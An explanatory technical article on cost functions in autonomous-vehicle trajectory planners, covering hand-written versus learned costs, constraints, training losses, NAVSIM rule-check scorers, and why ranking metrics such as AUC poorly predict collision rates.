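# Safety Verification of Learned Planners in Autonomous Driving

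## How does a planner choose a trajectory by its cost?

An autonomous vehicle's software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. The planner is the part of that software that decides where the vehicle goes over the next few seconds. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, which are possible future paths with timing, give each one a number called its cost, and choose the one with the lowest cost. Engineers wrote the whole cost as formulas in older systems, but in many newer ones a neural network trained on data computes some or all of it. Safety verification of such a planner is the attempt to show, by proof, statistics or testing, that it meets an exact statement of safe behaviour, and above all that it does not choose a collision it could have avoided.

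### The planning loop

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical arrangement, which the Chinese company Baidu ran on dozens of cars. Perception software turns sensor readings into a list of detected objects, and localization software places the car on a detailed map. A prediction module estimates how the other road users will move. The planner uses all of this to produce a trajectory, which a controller turns into steering, throttle and braking.

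Planning usually has layers. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes route planning (which roads to take), behaviour planning (whether to follow, change lane or yield) and trajectory planning (where the car will be at each moment). Costs can appear in any layer, but the trajectory determines whether two road users occupy the same place at the same time.

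A planner can generate candidate trajectories by combining a few fixed accelerations and turning rates. The planner that *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses in its simulations has three accelerations and five turning rates to choose from at each step, which gives 15 combinations. Each plan covers two seconds in four steps. The first step repeats the car's current controls because the computation takes time, and the three remaining steps give 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 candidates. Computing the cost of one candidate takes about a millisecond, and an 18-core computer working in parallel finds the lowest-cost candidate in under a quarter of a second.

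Other planners draw on a fixed library. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, grouped recorded human driving into 1,024 typical paths and 256 typical speed profiles, which combine into 262,144 trajectories. Their network first scores paths and speeds separately, discards most of them, and then scores only the combinations of the survivors. (A score is a cost with the sign reversed, so the highest score drives.)

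Some planners screen candidates before comparing their costs. Frenetix, an open-source planner described in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), first rejects candidates that are unsafe or physically infeasible, then picks the remaining candidate with the lowest cost.

The car then drives only the beginning of the chosen trajectory. In *RACP* (2024), a planner that prepares for several possible futures, the vehicle carries out only the first control input, then plans again from new observations. Baidu's planner looks at least eight seconds or 200 metres ahead, but the company wanted the system to react to an emergency within 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres. Most of any plan is therefore never driven, but the planner needs the later seconds to evaluate where the first fraction of a second leads.

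### A worked example

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the kerb. The prediction module predicts two possible futures: the pedestrian waits, with probability 0.9, or steps into the road, with probability 0.1. *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) describes a cost term suited to this case. The planner assigns each future a 1 if the candidate trajectory overlaps the obstacle and a 0 if it does not, then averages these values, weighted by probability. The term is 0.1 if the car keeps its speed, because it hits the pedestrian only in the second future, and 0 if the car brakes.

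Let the total cost be:

cost = 100 × estimated collision probability + progress lost + 0.5 × discomfort

| Candidate | Estimated collision probability | Progress lost | Discomfort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 + 8 + 3 = 11 |
| Keep speed | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 |

Keeping speed is cheaper by one point. The car keeps its speed and accepts an estimated 10% chance of hitting the pedestrian.

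The planner has made this choice without any malfunction. The prediction may be accurate, the arithmetic is right, and the planner has found the true minimum of the cost its engineers gave it. Replanning reduces the risk somewhat. A tenth of a second later the car compares its options again, perhaps with the pedestrian now visibly moving, and it may brake then, but with less road left to brake in. A car that met ten such pedestrians and held to its choice each time would have about a 65% chance of hitting at least one, if the estimates were right and the cases independent.

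Raising the collision weight above 110 makes the car brake in this scene, but the planner will still keep its speed whenever the estimated collision probability is below 11 divided by the weight. With a weight of 1,000, that threshold is 1.1%. If braking lost 40 units of progress instead of 8, the 11 would become 43, and the threshold at the same weight would rise to 4.3%. The risk the car will take therefore depends on the other terms in the sum as well as the collision weight, and it changes from scene to scene even when engineers keep that weight fixed.

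### Costs and constraints

A constraint is a condition that a candidate must meet before the planner considers its cost. In the example, if the planner discards every candidate with an estimated collision probability above 1%, it rejects keeping speed and the car brakes, whether the cost of braking is 11 or 11,000. The other terms in the summed cost can outweigh any single term, but not a constraint. In the standard form of trajectory planning, as Hu and colleagues write it, the planner minimises a summed cost subject to the constraint that the vehicle's state stays in collision-free space.

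Real planners combine cost terms and hard constraints. In the path-planning step of Baidu's system, collision is one term in the total cost. The term is zero when an obstacle is far away, rises as the gap narrows, and jumps to a large value once the car would enter a safety buffer. Traffic regulations are a hard constraint.

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) use risk as both a cost and a constraint. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, and add it to the costs for comfort and mobility (reaching the destination quickly). They also set a maximum acceptable risk. In one of their scenarios, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed that maximum, so the car must stay behind them no matter how much time it loses.

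Constraints also create problems. The limit cannot sensibly be zero, since a vehicle that tolerated no risk would often not move. When no candidate meets the limit, Geisslinger and colleagues' algorithm drops comfort and mobility from the cost and chooses by risk alone until an acceptable candidate appears again. No choice of limit corrects for perception errors, because the constraint applies to the *estimated* probability. If perception misses the pedestrian, keeping speed has an estimated risk of zero and meets the limit.

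*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares methods on a small problem in which the shortest path to a goal crosses an unsafe region. Penalizing risk produces a path that cuts through part of the region, while giving safety strict priority produces a longer path around it. A constraint on risk can produce either path, depending on how much risk it permits.

The third option is to rank the rules in strict priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed rulebooks, which rank rules by importance instead of adding up their violations, and described their use on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A planner with a fully ranked list compares two candidate trajectories on the most important rule first, and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

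Very large weights can only partly imitate such a ranking. Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lexicographic Descent* that a finite weighted sum generally permits trade-offs between levels of priority. For any two given candidates, some weight is large enough to put them in the right order, as 110 was for the pedestrian. But the weight needed depends on the pair, and in general no finite weight works for all pairs.

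Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, worked out when a weighted sum gives the same answer as strict priority. This matters because exact ranking needs a separate optimisation for each level, plus one more, in every planning cycle. Their theory covers convex problems, in which any blend of two permissible plans is also permissible. This excludes choices such as whether to pass a van on the left or the right. If the penalty grows in proportion to the violation, suitable finite weights can exist. If it grows with the square of the violation, no finite weight is enough wherever a rule actually constrains the planner, and raising the weight only shrinks the remaining violation. In simulated driving, no single weight stayed valid through all the sampled moments of an episode, and the median weight remained valid for one sampling interval.

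### Planners without a cost

*Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts planners that compare candidate trajectories with networks such as UniAD and TransFuser, which take in sensor data and output a single trajectory. These networks are simple and fast, but according to the paper, they tend to produce an average of the options when several manoeuvres are reasonable.

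The learned part of SafetyNet, a system that drove a real car in San Francisco, is another planner of this kind. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 300 hours of human driving to stay close to the human driver's position and heading at each moment, with small penalties for jerky or sharply curving motion. The training objective doesn't measure collisions. The network outputs only one trajectory, so an engineer has no rejected alternatives to examine but can still test that trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is an advantage over networks that output steering and throttle directly, because software can check a trajectory for collisions and for leaving the road.

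A cost helps the verifier because people can read and change it. Frenetix exposes thirteen named weights, including ones for acceleration, distance to obstacles and distance from the lane centre. *PlannerForge* (2026), a framework for testing planners, adjusts these weights through presets. The "Safety" preset sets the weights for obstacles and predicted motion to their maximum, while "Sporty" lowers the weight for predicted motion and raises the weight for keeping to the desired speed.

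Engineers can also override a cost while the car is driving. The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) samples 512 candidate trajectories, and a network gives each one a cost between 0 and 100 at every time step. An outside signal, such as a traffic light that broadcasts its state, can then supply a penalty *E* between 0 and 1. The planner replaces the learned cost with (1 − *E*) × learned cost + *E* × 100, so at *E* = 1 the cost is 100 whatever the network predicted. In a demonstration at a red light, the planner with this correction found a path that obeyed the signal. Another planner had proposed only trajectories that entered the junction, so re-ranking them could not have helped.

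The repair still changes a cost rather than adding a constraint. The planner also never computes a cost for the trajectory the car drives, which is a blend of similar candidates. It uses a weighted average of the candidates' costs instead. A person who inspects the costs therefore sees only values for trajectories near the one the car will drive.

An engineer also learns less from a cost when a network computes it. If a formula gives braking a cost of 11, the engineer can see why, but a network shows only the number. Hu and colleagues name this opacity as a main reason learned planners are hard to verify.

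### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, which states exactly what must hold, in which situations and under which assumptions. For example, a specification might require the planner to select a candidate with an estimated collision probability of at most 1% whenever one exists. The planner in the worked example fails this specification, and the table above gives a counterexample. If the planner applies the 1% constraint before comparing costs, it meets the specification, which can be shown with a short proof about the selection step that requires no knowledge of traffic.

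Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one, and this one plainly is not. A limit of 1% per decision is very loose for a car that makes several decisions a second. The rule also does not require the estimates to be accurate, so a car could satisfy it while driving into every pedestrian it failed to detect. An adequate specification of collision avoidance would have to refer to actual collisions and include assumptions about sensors and about what other road users may do.

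In mathematics and computer science, a certificate is a proof or statistical bound which establishes that a specification holds. Certification can also mean an authority's approval of a product after reviewing the evidence. Either can exist without the other. The "weight certificates" of Hajieghrary and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics are mathematical. Each proves that a particular weight reproduces strict priority in a particular planning problem. They state that "safety" in their paper is only the name of a priority level, and that they claim neither a guarantee against collisions nor compliance with any legal standard.

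When proof is not feasible, the evidence comes from tests. An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with recorded driving. The plans do not affect what happens next, so the test cannot show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation or on the road, and its actions change the situations it faces next.

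## Which parts of the cost are written by hand, and which are learned?

The cost in the pedestrian example was a formula that an engineer could read and correct. Few recent planners use a cost like that. Of the rest, some keep the formulas but fit their weights to human driving, and others replace the formulas with a neural network.

### Hand-written terms with hand-tuned weights

In the oldest design, engineers write every term and choose every weight. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, start from a cost of this type. Its terms penalise straying from the lane, missing the desired speed, large steering angles and abrupt control. If *P* is the estimated probability of colliding with any other road user, the collision part is:

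risk cost = 100 × *P* + a very large penalty if *P* exceeds a threshold of 0.05

Below 5%, risk trades off against speed and comfort. Above 5%, the large penalty is meant to outweigh everything else.

Tuning such weights is slow. According to *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, engineers spend much of their development time re-tuning planners because other parts of the software keep changing.

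Martinez-Baselga and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that can re-tune the weights while the car is driving. A passenger might say that they feel dizzy or are running late. The model then rates six weights on a scale of 1 to 10, and the software scales the engineers' default weights accordingly. Before the change takes effect, the passenger sees a description of it in everyday language and must approve it. The model can adjust the weight of 100 on *P*, but not the very large penalty.

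One set of weights led to a collision in simulation. The researchers had told the model that the car had safely joined a lane and that the path ahead was clear, then used the resulting weights from the start of a merge, when neither was true. The published ratings imply that the weight on *P* stayed at 100. The weight on speed rose by 40% and the penalty on acceleration fell by 40%. The planner accepted more risk even though the weight on *P* had not changed, as the pedestrian example would suggest. The large penalty did not prevent the crash. Such a penalty takes effect too late if the estimated probability stays below 5% until the car can no longer brake in time.

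### Hand-written terms with learned weights

The planner in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning* has 30 hand-written cost terms, and its developers at Uber fitted the weights to recordings of careful human drivers. The simplest version has one weight per term. The most detailed version gives each term a separate weight for every combination of three manoeuvres and 21 time steps. That makes 1,890 weights, which would be virtually impossible to tune by hand.

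The main training method is a max-margin loss. (A loss is a number that training tries to make small.) For each recorded scene, the training program generates alternatives to what the human did and computes:

loss = cost(human) + the largest value of [difference(alternative, human) − cost(alternative)]

Minimizing the loss pushes the cost of the human's trajectory below that of every alternative. The target difference in cost is the distance between the two trajectories, plus fixed amounts if the alternative involves another manoeuvre or an undesirable outcome. The training procedure also keeps all weights positive, so an overlap with an obstacle always adds to the cost, by an amount learned from the data.

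*Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sets the weights for collisions and red lights by hand, at 10, and learns the other seven, which cover speed, comfort and following the route. In 100 replayed traffic scenes, the car collided or left its route in 13 with hand-tuned weights and in 5 with learned ones. The collision weight was the same both times, so the gain came from rebalancing the other terms. The sample is small, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car.

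A large fixed weight does not make a term a constraint. This planner multiplies each term by its weight and takes half the square of the result. With a weight of 10, a car that comes 10 centimetres closer than the required safe distance adds ½ × (10 × 0.1)² = 0.5 to the cost, and one that comes a metre too close adds 50. Small intrusions therefore add little to the cost, a weakness of squared penalties that Hajieghrary and colleagues identified. The safe distance includes a buffer, so a small intrusion is not yet a collision.

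### A learned cost for every place and moment

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) replaces the hand-written cost formulas with a network. The network takes in laser scans and a detailed map, and outputs a cost volume, which is a grid giving the cost of every 20-centimetre square around the car at half-second intervals over three seconds. The planner samples trajectories that the car could physically drive, adds up the costs of each trajectory's positions at the corresponding times, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. The cost volume contains no separate collision term, so squares where a vehicle will be have a high cost only if the network has learned to assign them one.

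Nobody can say what the right cost of a square would be, so Zeng and colleagues also used a max-margin loss. For each scene it is:

loss = the largest value, over sampled alternatives, of Σₜ max(0, *c*(human, *t*) − *c*(alternative, *t*) + *d* + *γ*)

Here *c* is the cost at time *t*, *d* is the distance in metres between the human's position and the alternative, and *γ* is a fixed penalty that applies if the alternative breaks a traffic rule or hits a vehicle at that moment. Suppose the human's position costs 20, the alternative is 2 metres away and hits a vehicle, and *γ* is 10. The loss at that moment is zero only if the alternative costs at least 20 + 2 + 10 = 32. If the network assigns it a cost of 25, the loss is 7, and training widens the gap between the two costs. When Zeng and colleagues left out *γ*, the share of plans that overlapped another vehicle within three seconds rose from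 0.78% to 1.40%.

This loss compares each alternative with the human's trajectory but not with other alternatives. Suppose that, at the same moment, one alternative is 1 metre from the human's position and hits a vehicle, while another brakes safely and is 15 metres behind the human's position. For zero loss, the first must cost at least 20 + 1 + 10 = 31 and the second at least 20 + 15 = 35. Costs of exactly 31 and 35 meet this requirement but rank the collision ahead of the safe stop. This does no harm when some candidate resembles what a human would do. If none does, the planner may choose the collision, even though training reduced the loss to zero. A larger *γ* raises the minimum cost of the colliding alternative but puts no upper limit on the cost of the safe one.

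Engineers accept these drawbacks because learned costs have performed better. Zeng and colleagues compared theirs with a manual cost that used the same sampling method and was computed from detected vehicles and their predicted motion. The manual cost was 0 on any road the car could take, 255 inside a vehicle's outline and 100 everywhere else. Within three seconds, 2.21% of the plans chosen with the manual cost overlapped another vehicle, compared with 0.78% for the learned cost. The learned cost also produced plans closer to what the human driver did. One likely reason is that the manual cost treats each predicted outline as certain, while a network can represent uncertainty, for instance by assigning a moderate cost to the area around a vehicle that might turn.

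The manual cost was a weak baseline, however. It included no safety distance and no probabilities. Driving through a vehicle for one time step added 255, while leaving the road for three steps added 300, so the collision could receive the lower cost. Uber's planner with 30 hand-written terms had an overlap rate of 0.83% over the same three seconds. That test used other recordings, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that careful formulas with learned weights may come close to a fully learned cost.

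ST-P3, a 2022 planner, applies the cost volume to camera-only driving. It combines the learned volume with hand-written terms for safety, comfort and progress. Another network then adjusts the lowest-cost trajectory, so the car does not drive exactly the trajectory that the planner scored.

### Scorers trained on rule checks

Human driving shows what to do but contains few examples of what goes wrong. A scorer can learn about failures from a program that checks simulated trajectories against written rules. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, used the checks of NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates four-second plans on recorded drives. NAVSIM combines its checks into one score:

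score = NC × DAC × DDC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

| Part | What it measures | How it enters the score |
|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | Multiplied |
| DAC | The car stays on the drivable area | Multiplied |
| DDC | The car drives in the permitted direction | Multiplied |
| TTC | The car is never about to hit something if everyone keeps their current speed and direction | Averaged, weight 5 |
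| C | Acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits | Averaged, weight 2 |
| EP | Progress along the route | Averaged, weight 5 |

Each part lies between 0 and 1. If any multiplied part is zero, the whole score is zero, so these parts act almost like constraints. A plan that breaks no rule but makes no progress still scores 7/12, or about 0.58.

NAVSIM counts a collision as the car's fault in three cases: the moving car hits something stationary, its front hits a moving road user, or it collides sideways while straddling lanes or off the drivable area. The car is not at fault if it is standing still, if another vehicle hits it from behind, or if another vehicle drives into its side while the car keeps to its lane. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets NC to 0, and one with a static object such as a traffic cone sets it to 0.5. Other collisions do not lower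 NC, because the other road users in NAVSIM follow their recorded paths and cannot brake for the car. A scorer trained on NC therefore learns to predict only at-fault collisions.

To train the scorer, Li and colleagues fixed a library of up to 8,192 trajectories and ran the checks on every one of them in every training scene. The checking program had the true positions of all objects. The network had only camera images and laser scans, and had to predict the result of each check as a number *s* between 0 and 1. If the true result is *y*, the loss for one check is:

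loss = −[*y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*)]

If a trajectory collides (*y* = 0), the loss is 2.3 when the network gives it a 0.9 chance of passing and 0.1 when the network gives it a 0.1 chance. Unlike the max-margin losses, this loss trains the network directly on colliding and safe alternatives, whether or not they resemble the human's trajectory.

The rules are hand-written, but they require the true positions of surrounding objects, which the car doesn't have while driving. Li and colleagues tested applying hand-written checks to the objects that the car's own perception detects. This raised the NAVSIM score of a planner trained only on human driving from 79.7 to 79.9 out of 100. Training the network to predict the results of the checks raised it to 82.6. A rule-based planner that had the true positions scored 89.1.

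The planner then combines the predictions into a cost:

cost = −[*w*₁ log(similarity to human driving) + *w*₂ log NC + *w*₃ log DAC + *w*₄ log(5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP)]

With *w*₁ at 0 and the other weights at 1, this would rank trajectories by their predicted NAVSIM score, apart from DDC, which Li and colleagues left out because of a software problem. They chose the weights by trying many combinations. The best values usually lay between 0.1 and 1 for NC and DAC, and between 1 and 10 for the averaged part. Such weights can reverse a ranking. The example below sets *w*₂ to 0.5 and *w*₄ to 5, and assumes that the two candidates are equal in everything not shown, with perfect marks for comfort and DAC:

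| Candidate | NC | TTC | EP | Score by NAVSIM's formula | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 | −11.9 |
| Patient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.82 | −11.5 |

NAVSIM's formula scores the patient candidate higher, but the planner picks the hurried one, with a predicted 20% chance of an at-fault collision, because the tuned weights give it a lower cost. The weights can be wrong in a particular scene like this even though they improved the results overall, raising the planner's score from 83.0 to 85.7 and the NC part from 97.9 to 98.1.

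Later scorers predict the results of more checks. In *Hydra-MDP++*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) saw their planner break traffic rules, drift from the lane centre and waver between successive plans. The original checks did not fully cover any of these faults, so the team added checks for red lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans. Such a scorer still cannot learn from the checks about a danger that none of them describes.

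*FlowR2A* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the results of the checks to generate candidates as well. Its network learns which trajectories go with which results, and the planner then generates candidates by giving the network high target scores. A scorer picks the final trajectory. The best-scoring trajectories often lie at the edge of what the safety rules allow, because making more progress raises the score. In an early version, setting higher target scores made the plans worse overall. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the network the projected time to collision at each moment instead of a single pass or fail, and by adding a little noise to the progress values during training.

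### Costs over reachable trajectories

Much of a cost volume covers places that the car cannot reach in the next three seconds, and training effort spent there is wasted. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore have their network compute costs only along trajectories that the car could physically drive. Their loss again compares candidates with the human's trajectory:

loss = the average, over the 32 worst candidates, of max(0, cost(human) − cost(candidate) + margin)

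The margin grows with the candidate's distance from the human's trajectory, and jumps if the candidate collides or leaves the road. So even a candidate close to the human's trajectory must have a much higher cost if it collides. Zeng and colleagues' *γ* serves the same purpose, but Abouelazm and colleagues emphasize it more and train on 32 candidates at once instead of only the worst one.

They trained the same planner with different margins and counted how often its plans collided in recorded scenes:

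| Margin depends on | Collisions, nuScenes recordings | Collisions, German recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human only | 0.20% | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road only | 0.11% | 1.48% |
| Both | 0.07% | 0.68% |

Dropping the distance part made collisions more frequent, although that part has nothing to do with safety. The researchers think it keeps the planner close to the way people drive. The nuScenes test has only about 6,000 frames, so 0.07% is around four frames and the differences there rest on very few cases. The German recordings, which the planner had not trained on, give a clearer result. This loss still does not compare candidates with each other, so training does not guarantee that every safe candidate has a lower cost than every colliding one. The next section covers how often such costs misrank candidates in practice.

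### Aurora's proposer-ranker

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, combines a learned cost with handwritten rules. One part of its planner proposes trajectories, and another ranks them using a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed. The reward is learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The method assumes that human drivers usually choose low-cost trajectories, but not always:

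probability of a trajectory = exp(−its cost) / the sum of exp(−cost) over all trajectories

A trajectory that costs 3 units more than another is then about 20 times less likely. Training adjusts the cost to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, which lowers the cost of what people did and raises the cost of the alternatives. The basic method uses no collision labels. It learns a high cost for crashes because good drivers do not crash. For the same reason, the recordings contain little information about how much worse a crash is than an odd but harmless manoeuvre.

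Aurora adds written rules, called invariants, that the truck must always follow. A rule that excludes a proposal works as a constraint. Engineers can state such a rule exactly and check that the software applies it, which they cannot do with the learned reward. The software still relies on perception to determine whether the rule applies.

### Hand-written terms with learned inputs

The same dependence affects every hand-written collision term. The formula may be simple, but it works on detected objects and predicted movements, and in most current systems networks produce both. In the pedestrian example, the prediction module gave a probability of 0.10 that the pedestrian would step into the road. Suppose the true probability is 0.30:

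| | Cost with the predicted 0.10 | Cost with the true 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 11 | 11 |
| Keep speed | 10 | 30 |
| The planner's choice | Keep speed | Brake |

The formula and its weight are good enough here, because the car would brake if the predicted probability were right. Because the prediction is wrong, the car keeps its speed and runs a 30% risk of hitting the pedestrian. Over ten such encounters, the chance of hitting at least one pedestrian is 97%, instead of the 65% that the predictions imply.

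Underestimating the probability by a factor of three has the same effect as dividing the collision weight by three. A larger weight can make up for that, but not for a pedestrian whom perception misses entirely. With a weight of 200, the cost of keeping speed would be 20 even with the wrong prediction, and the car would brake.

The planners in this section depend on learned inputs in different ways:

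| Planner | Source of the collision part | What it uses while driving |
|---|---|---|
| *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles* | Formula, learned weight | Detected objects and all their predicted futures, weighted by probability |
| Huang and colleagues | Formula, fixed weight | The single most likely predicted future |
| Martinez-Baselga and colleagues | Formula, weight partly set by a language model | Predicted probabilities of other road users' positions |
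| Zeng and colleagues | Network | Laser scans and map |
| Hydra-MDP, by Li and colleagues | Network trained on rule checks | Camera images and laser scans |
| Abouelazm and colleagues | Network trained with a collision margin | Camera images and several predicted futures |

In the pedestrian example, the most likely future is that the pedestrian waits, whether the chance of stepping out is 10% or 30%. Huang and colleagues' safety term would be zero in both cases, so even a perfectly accurate probability would not change the plan.

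During training, errors in the planned trajectory change the prediction network as well as the cost weights, so the network also learns to make predictions that lead to human-like plans. In one scene, it wrongly predicted that a cyclist would move in front of the car, and the car slowed down much as the human driver had. The researchers compare such predictions to a driver's beliefs. Training the network this way may improve the driving, but engineers can no longer treat the input to the safety term as a plain estimate of what will happen.

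Predictions can enter during training too. Abouelazm and colleagues tried three ways of deciding whether a candidate collides when setting the margin. The collision rate on nuScenes was 0.10% when they used what really happened, 0.12% when they used the most likely prediction, and 0.07% when they used several predicted futures. The last option may help because it also penalises collisions that could have happened but did not. It can also introduce prediction errors into the learned cost.

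Uber's results give an idea of how much learned inputs matter. In 5,500 difficult recorded scenes, its planner with 30 hand-written terms chose a trajectory that overlapped an obstacle within three seconds in about 45. About 19 scenes remained after the researchers excluded obstacles that perception had missed or that the prediction module had expected to stay clear of the car, along with vehicles more than 25 metres behind, which they assumed would react. So in more than half of the failures, the obstacle was either far behind the car or had been missed or mispredicted, so that the collision term did not penalise it. Proving the formula correct would not have prevented the failures caused by perception and prediction.

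## How often does a learned cost prefer a trajectory that collides?

In many of Uber's failures, perception or prediction gave a hand-written formula the wrong inputs. A learned cost can also fail when its inputs are correct, by assigning a colliding candidate a lower cost than a safe one. Abouelazm and colleagues measured how often their planner's cost does this. Other teams' 2026 results show how often such an error determines the planner's choice.

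### Pairs in the wrong order

The planner reduces its 512 sampled trajectories to 17 final candidates, one for each group of similar trajectories. Abouelazm and colleagues called a candidate unsafe if it hit another road user or left the drivable area at any point, and safe otherwise. They then compared every unsafe candidate with every safe one in the same scene:

AUC = (pairs in which the unsafe candidate costs more + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

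AUC ("area under the curve") is a standard measure of ranking accuracy. Random costs would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The published values are averages over the scenes that contained both safe and unsafe candidates. The researchers also computed the cost gap, the average cost of the unsafe candidates minus that of the safe ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | nuScenes recordings | German recordings |
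|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Pairs in the wrong order | 14% | 37% |
| Cost gap | 45.70 | 16.18 |

The German recordings were new to the network and came from a different car with slightly different cameras. On these recordings, the AUC fell from 0.86, nearly two-thirds of the way to chance. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because the German recordings lacked the detailed maps that mark the edge of the drivable area in nuScenes. The two AUCs may therefore not measure exactly the same thing.

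### Why ranking accuracy is weak evidence of safety

A cost that puts 14% of pairs in the wrong order can still lead to very few collisions, because most of those pairs do not affect the planner's choice. Suppose a scene has 7 unsafe and 10 safe candidates, which makes 70 pairs, and consider two costs:

| | Cost A | Cost B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | One unsafe candidate is cheaper than all 10 safe ones | One safe candidate costs more than all 7 unsafe ones, and another costs more than 3 of them |
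| Pairs in the wrong order | 10 | 10 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Lowest-cost candidate | Unsafe | Safe |

Costs A and B have the same AUC, but the planner makes a dangerous choice with A and a safe one with B. More generally, the planner picks an unsafe candidate only if its cost is lower than that of every safe one. With *U* unsafe candidates, at least 1/*U* of the safe-unsafe pairs are then in the wrong order. An AUC above 1 − 1/*U* therefore rules out an unsafe choice in that scene. A lower AUC allows an unsafe choice but does not imply one. With 10 safe candidates, the AUC could fall to 0.10 while the lowest-cost candidate was still safe.

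The experiment with different training margins shows that this matters in practice, once the German collision rates stand beside the AUC and cost gap:

| Margin depends on | AUC | Cost gap | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human only | 0.56 | 4.89 | 1.71% |
| Collisions and leaving the road only | 0.66 | 23.57 | 1.48% |
| Both | 0.63 | 16.18 | 0.68% |

The margin based only on collisions and leaving the road separated safe from unsafe candidates best, but its plans collided more than twice as often as those of the combined margin. An engineer who used AUC or the cost gap to pick the safer version would have picked the wrong one. The difference in collision rate, 0.8 percentage points, is more than a hundred frames, although neighbouring frames often show the same encounter. The nuScenes results are consistent with these.

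The mismatch arises partly because AUC treats leaving the road as unsafe, whereas the collision rate includes only collisions. Better recognition of road edges can therefore raise a cost's AUC without helping the planner avoid more vehicles. AUC also does not measure how the planner uses the costs. Two versions differed only in how the planner weighted similar candidates when blending them. Both had an AUC of 0.86, but one collided in 0.07% of nuScenes plans and the other in 0.14%.

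AUC is still useful for spotting a poor cost. When Abouelazm and colleagues trained their network with three different losses, the AUCs on nuScenes were 0.70, 0.79 and 0.86, and the corresponding collision rates were 0.33%, 0.12% and 0.07%. But a high AUC does not show that a cost is safe. The more relevant figure is how often the planner selects an unsafe trajectory when a safe one is available.

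### How often the final choice is wrong

NAVSIM can be used to estimate that figure because its rule checks can be applied to every candidate, not only the selected one. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains new scorers for two existing planners, DiffusionDrive, which proposes 20 trajectories per scene, and MeanFuser, which proposes 8. The table gives their average marks out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions over 12,146 test scenes. The last two rows are derived from the first two.

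| | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Selected proposal | 98.39 | 98.22 |
| Best proposal available | 99.76 | 99.26 |
| Points lost because no proposal did better | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Points lost through the scorer's choice | 1.37 | 1.04 |

In slightly more than 1% of scenes, the scorer selected a trajectory with an at-fault collision even though another proposal would have avoided it. Some of those alternatives may have broken another rule, for example by leaving the road. Both planners lost more points from the scorer's choices than from the lack of a safe proposal. The percentage is not a crash rate, because a real car would replan several times before the predicted impact.

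*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with 64 candidates per scene. The best candidate in each scene had an average NAVSIM score of 99.75 out of 100, while the selected one averaged 94.76. In 1.86% of scenes the selected trajectory scored zero, which normally means an at-fault collision or leaving the road. Because the best candidates averaged 99.75, every candidate can have scored zero in at most 0.25% of scenes. So in at least 1.6% of scenes, the scorer selected a trajectory that scored zero when a better one was available.

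Uncertainty about the future explains only part of these errors. *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes a scorer that, for training purposes, could use camera images recorded after the decision. Even with those images, its selections averaged 95.6, while the best choices from the same candidates, according to NAVSIM's exact checks, averaged 99.6.

### Why collisions are hard to learn

Because human driving contains few failures, planners trained on it mostly propose safe trajectories. In NAVSIM's training scenes, 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's proposals and 8.4% of MeanFuser's failed the collision check. That is an average of 3.3 colliding proposals per scene for DiffusionDrive and 0.7 for MeanFuser. Few proposals lie close to the boundary between passing and failing, where examples would help the scorer most.

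Two trajectories a few centimetres apart at that boundary can receive opposite labels, so the network must produce very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Rao and colleagues showed how abruptly the labels change by smoothly bending and stretching recorded human trajectories, then scoring the results with NAVSIM's checks. About 49% scored 100, 34% scored zero, and only 17% fell in between.

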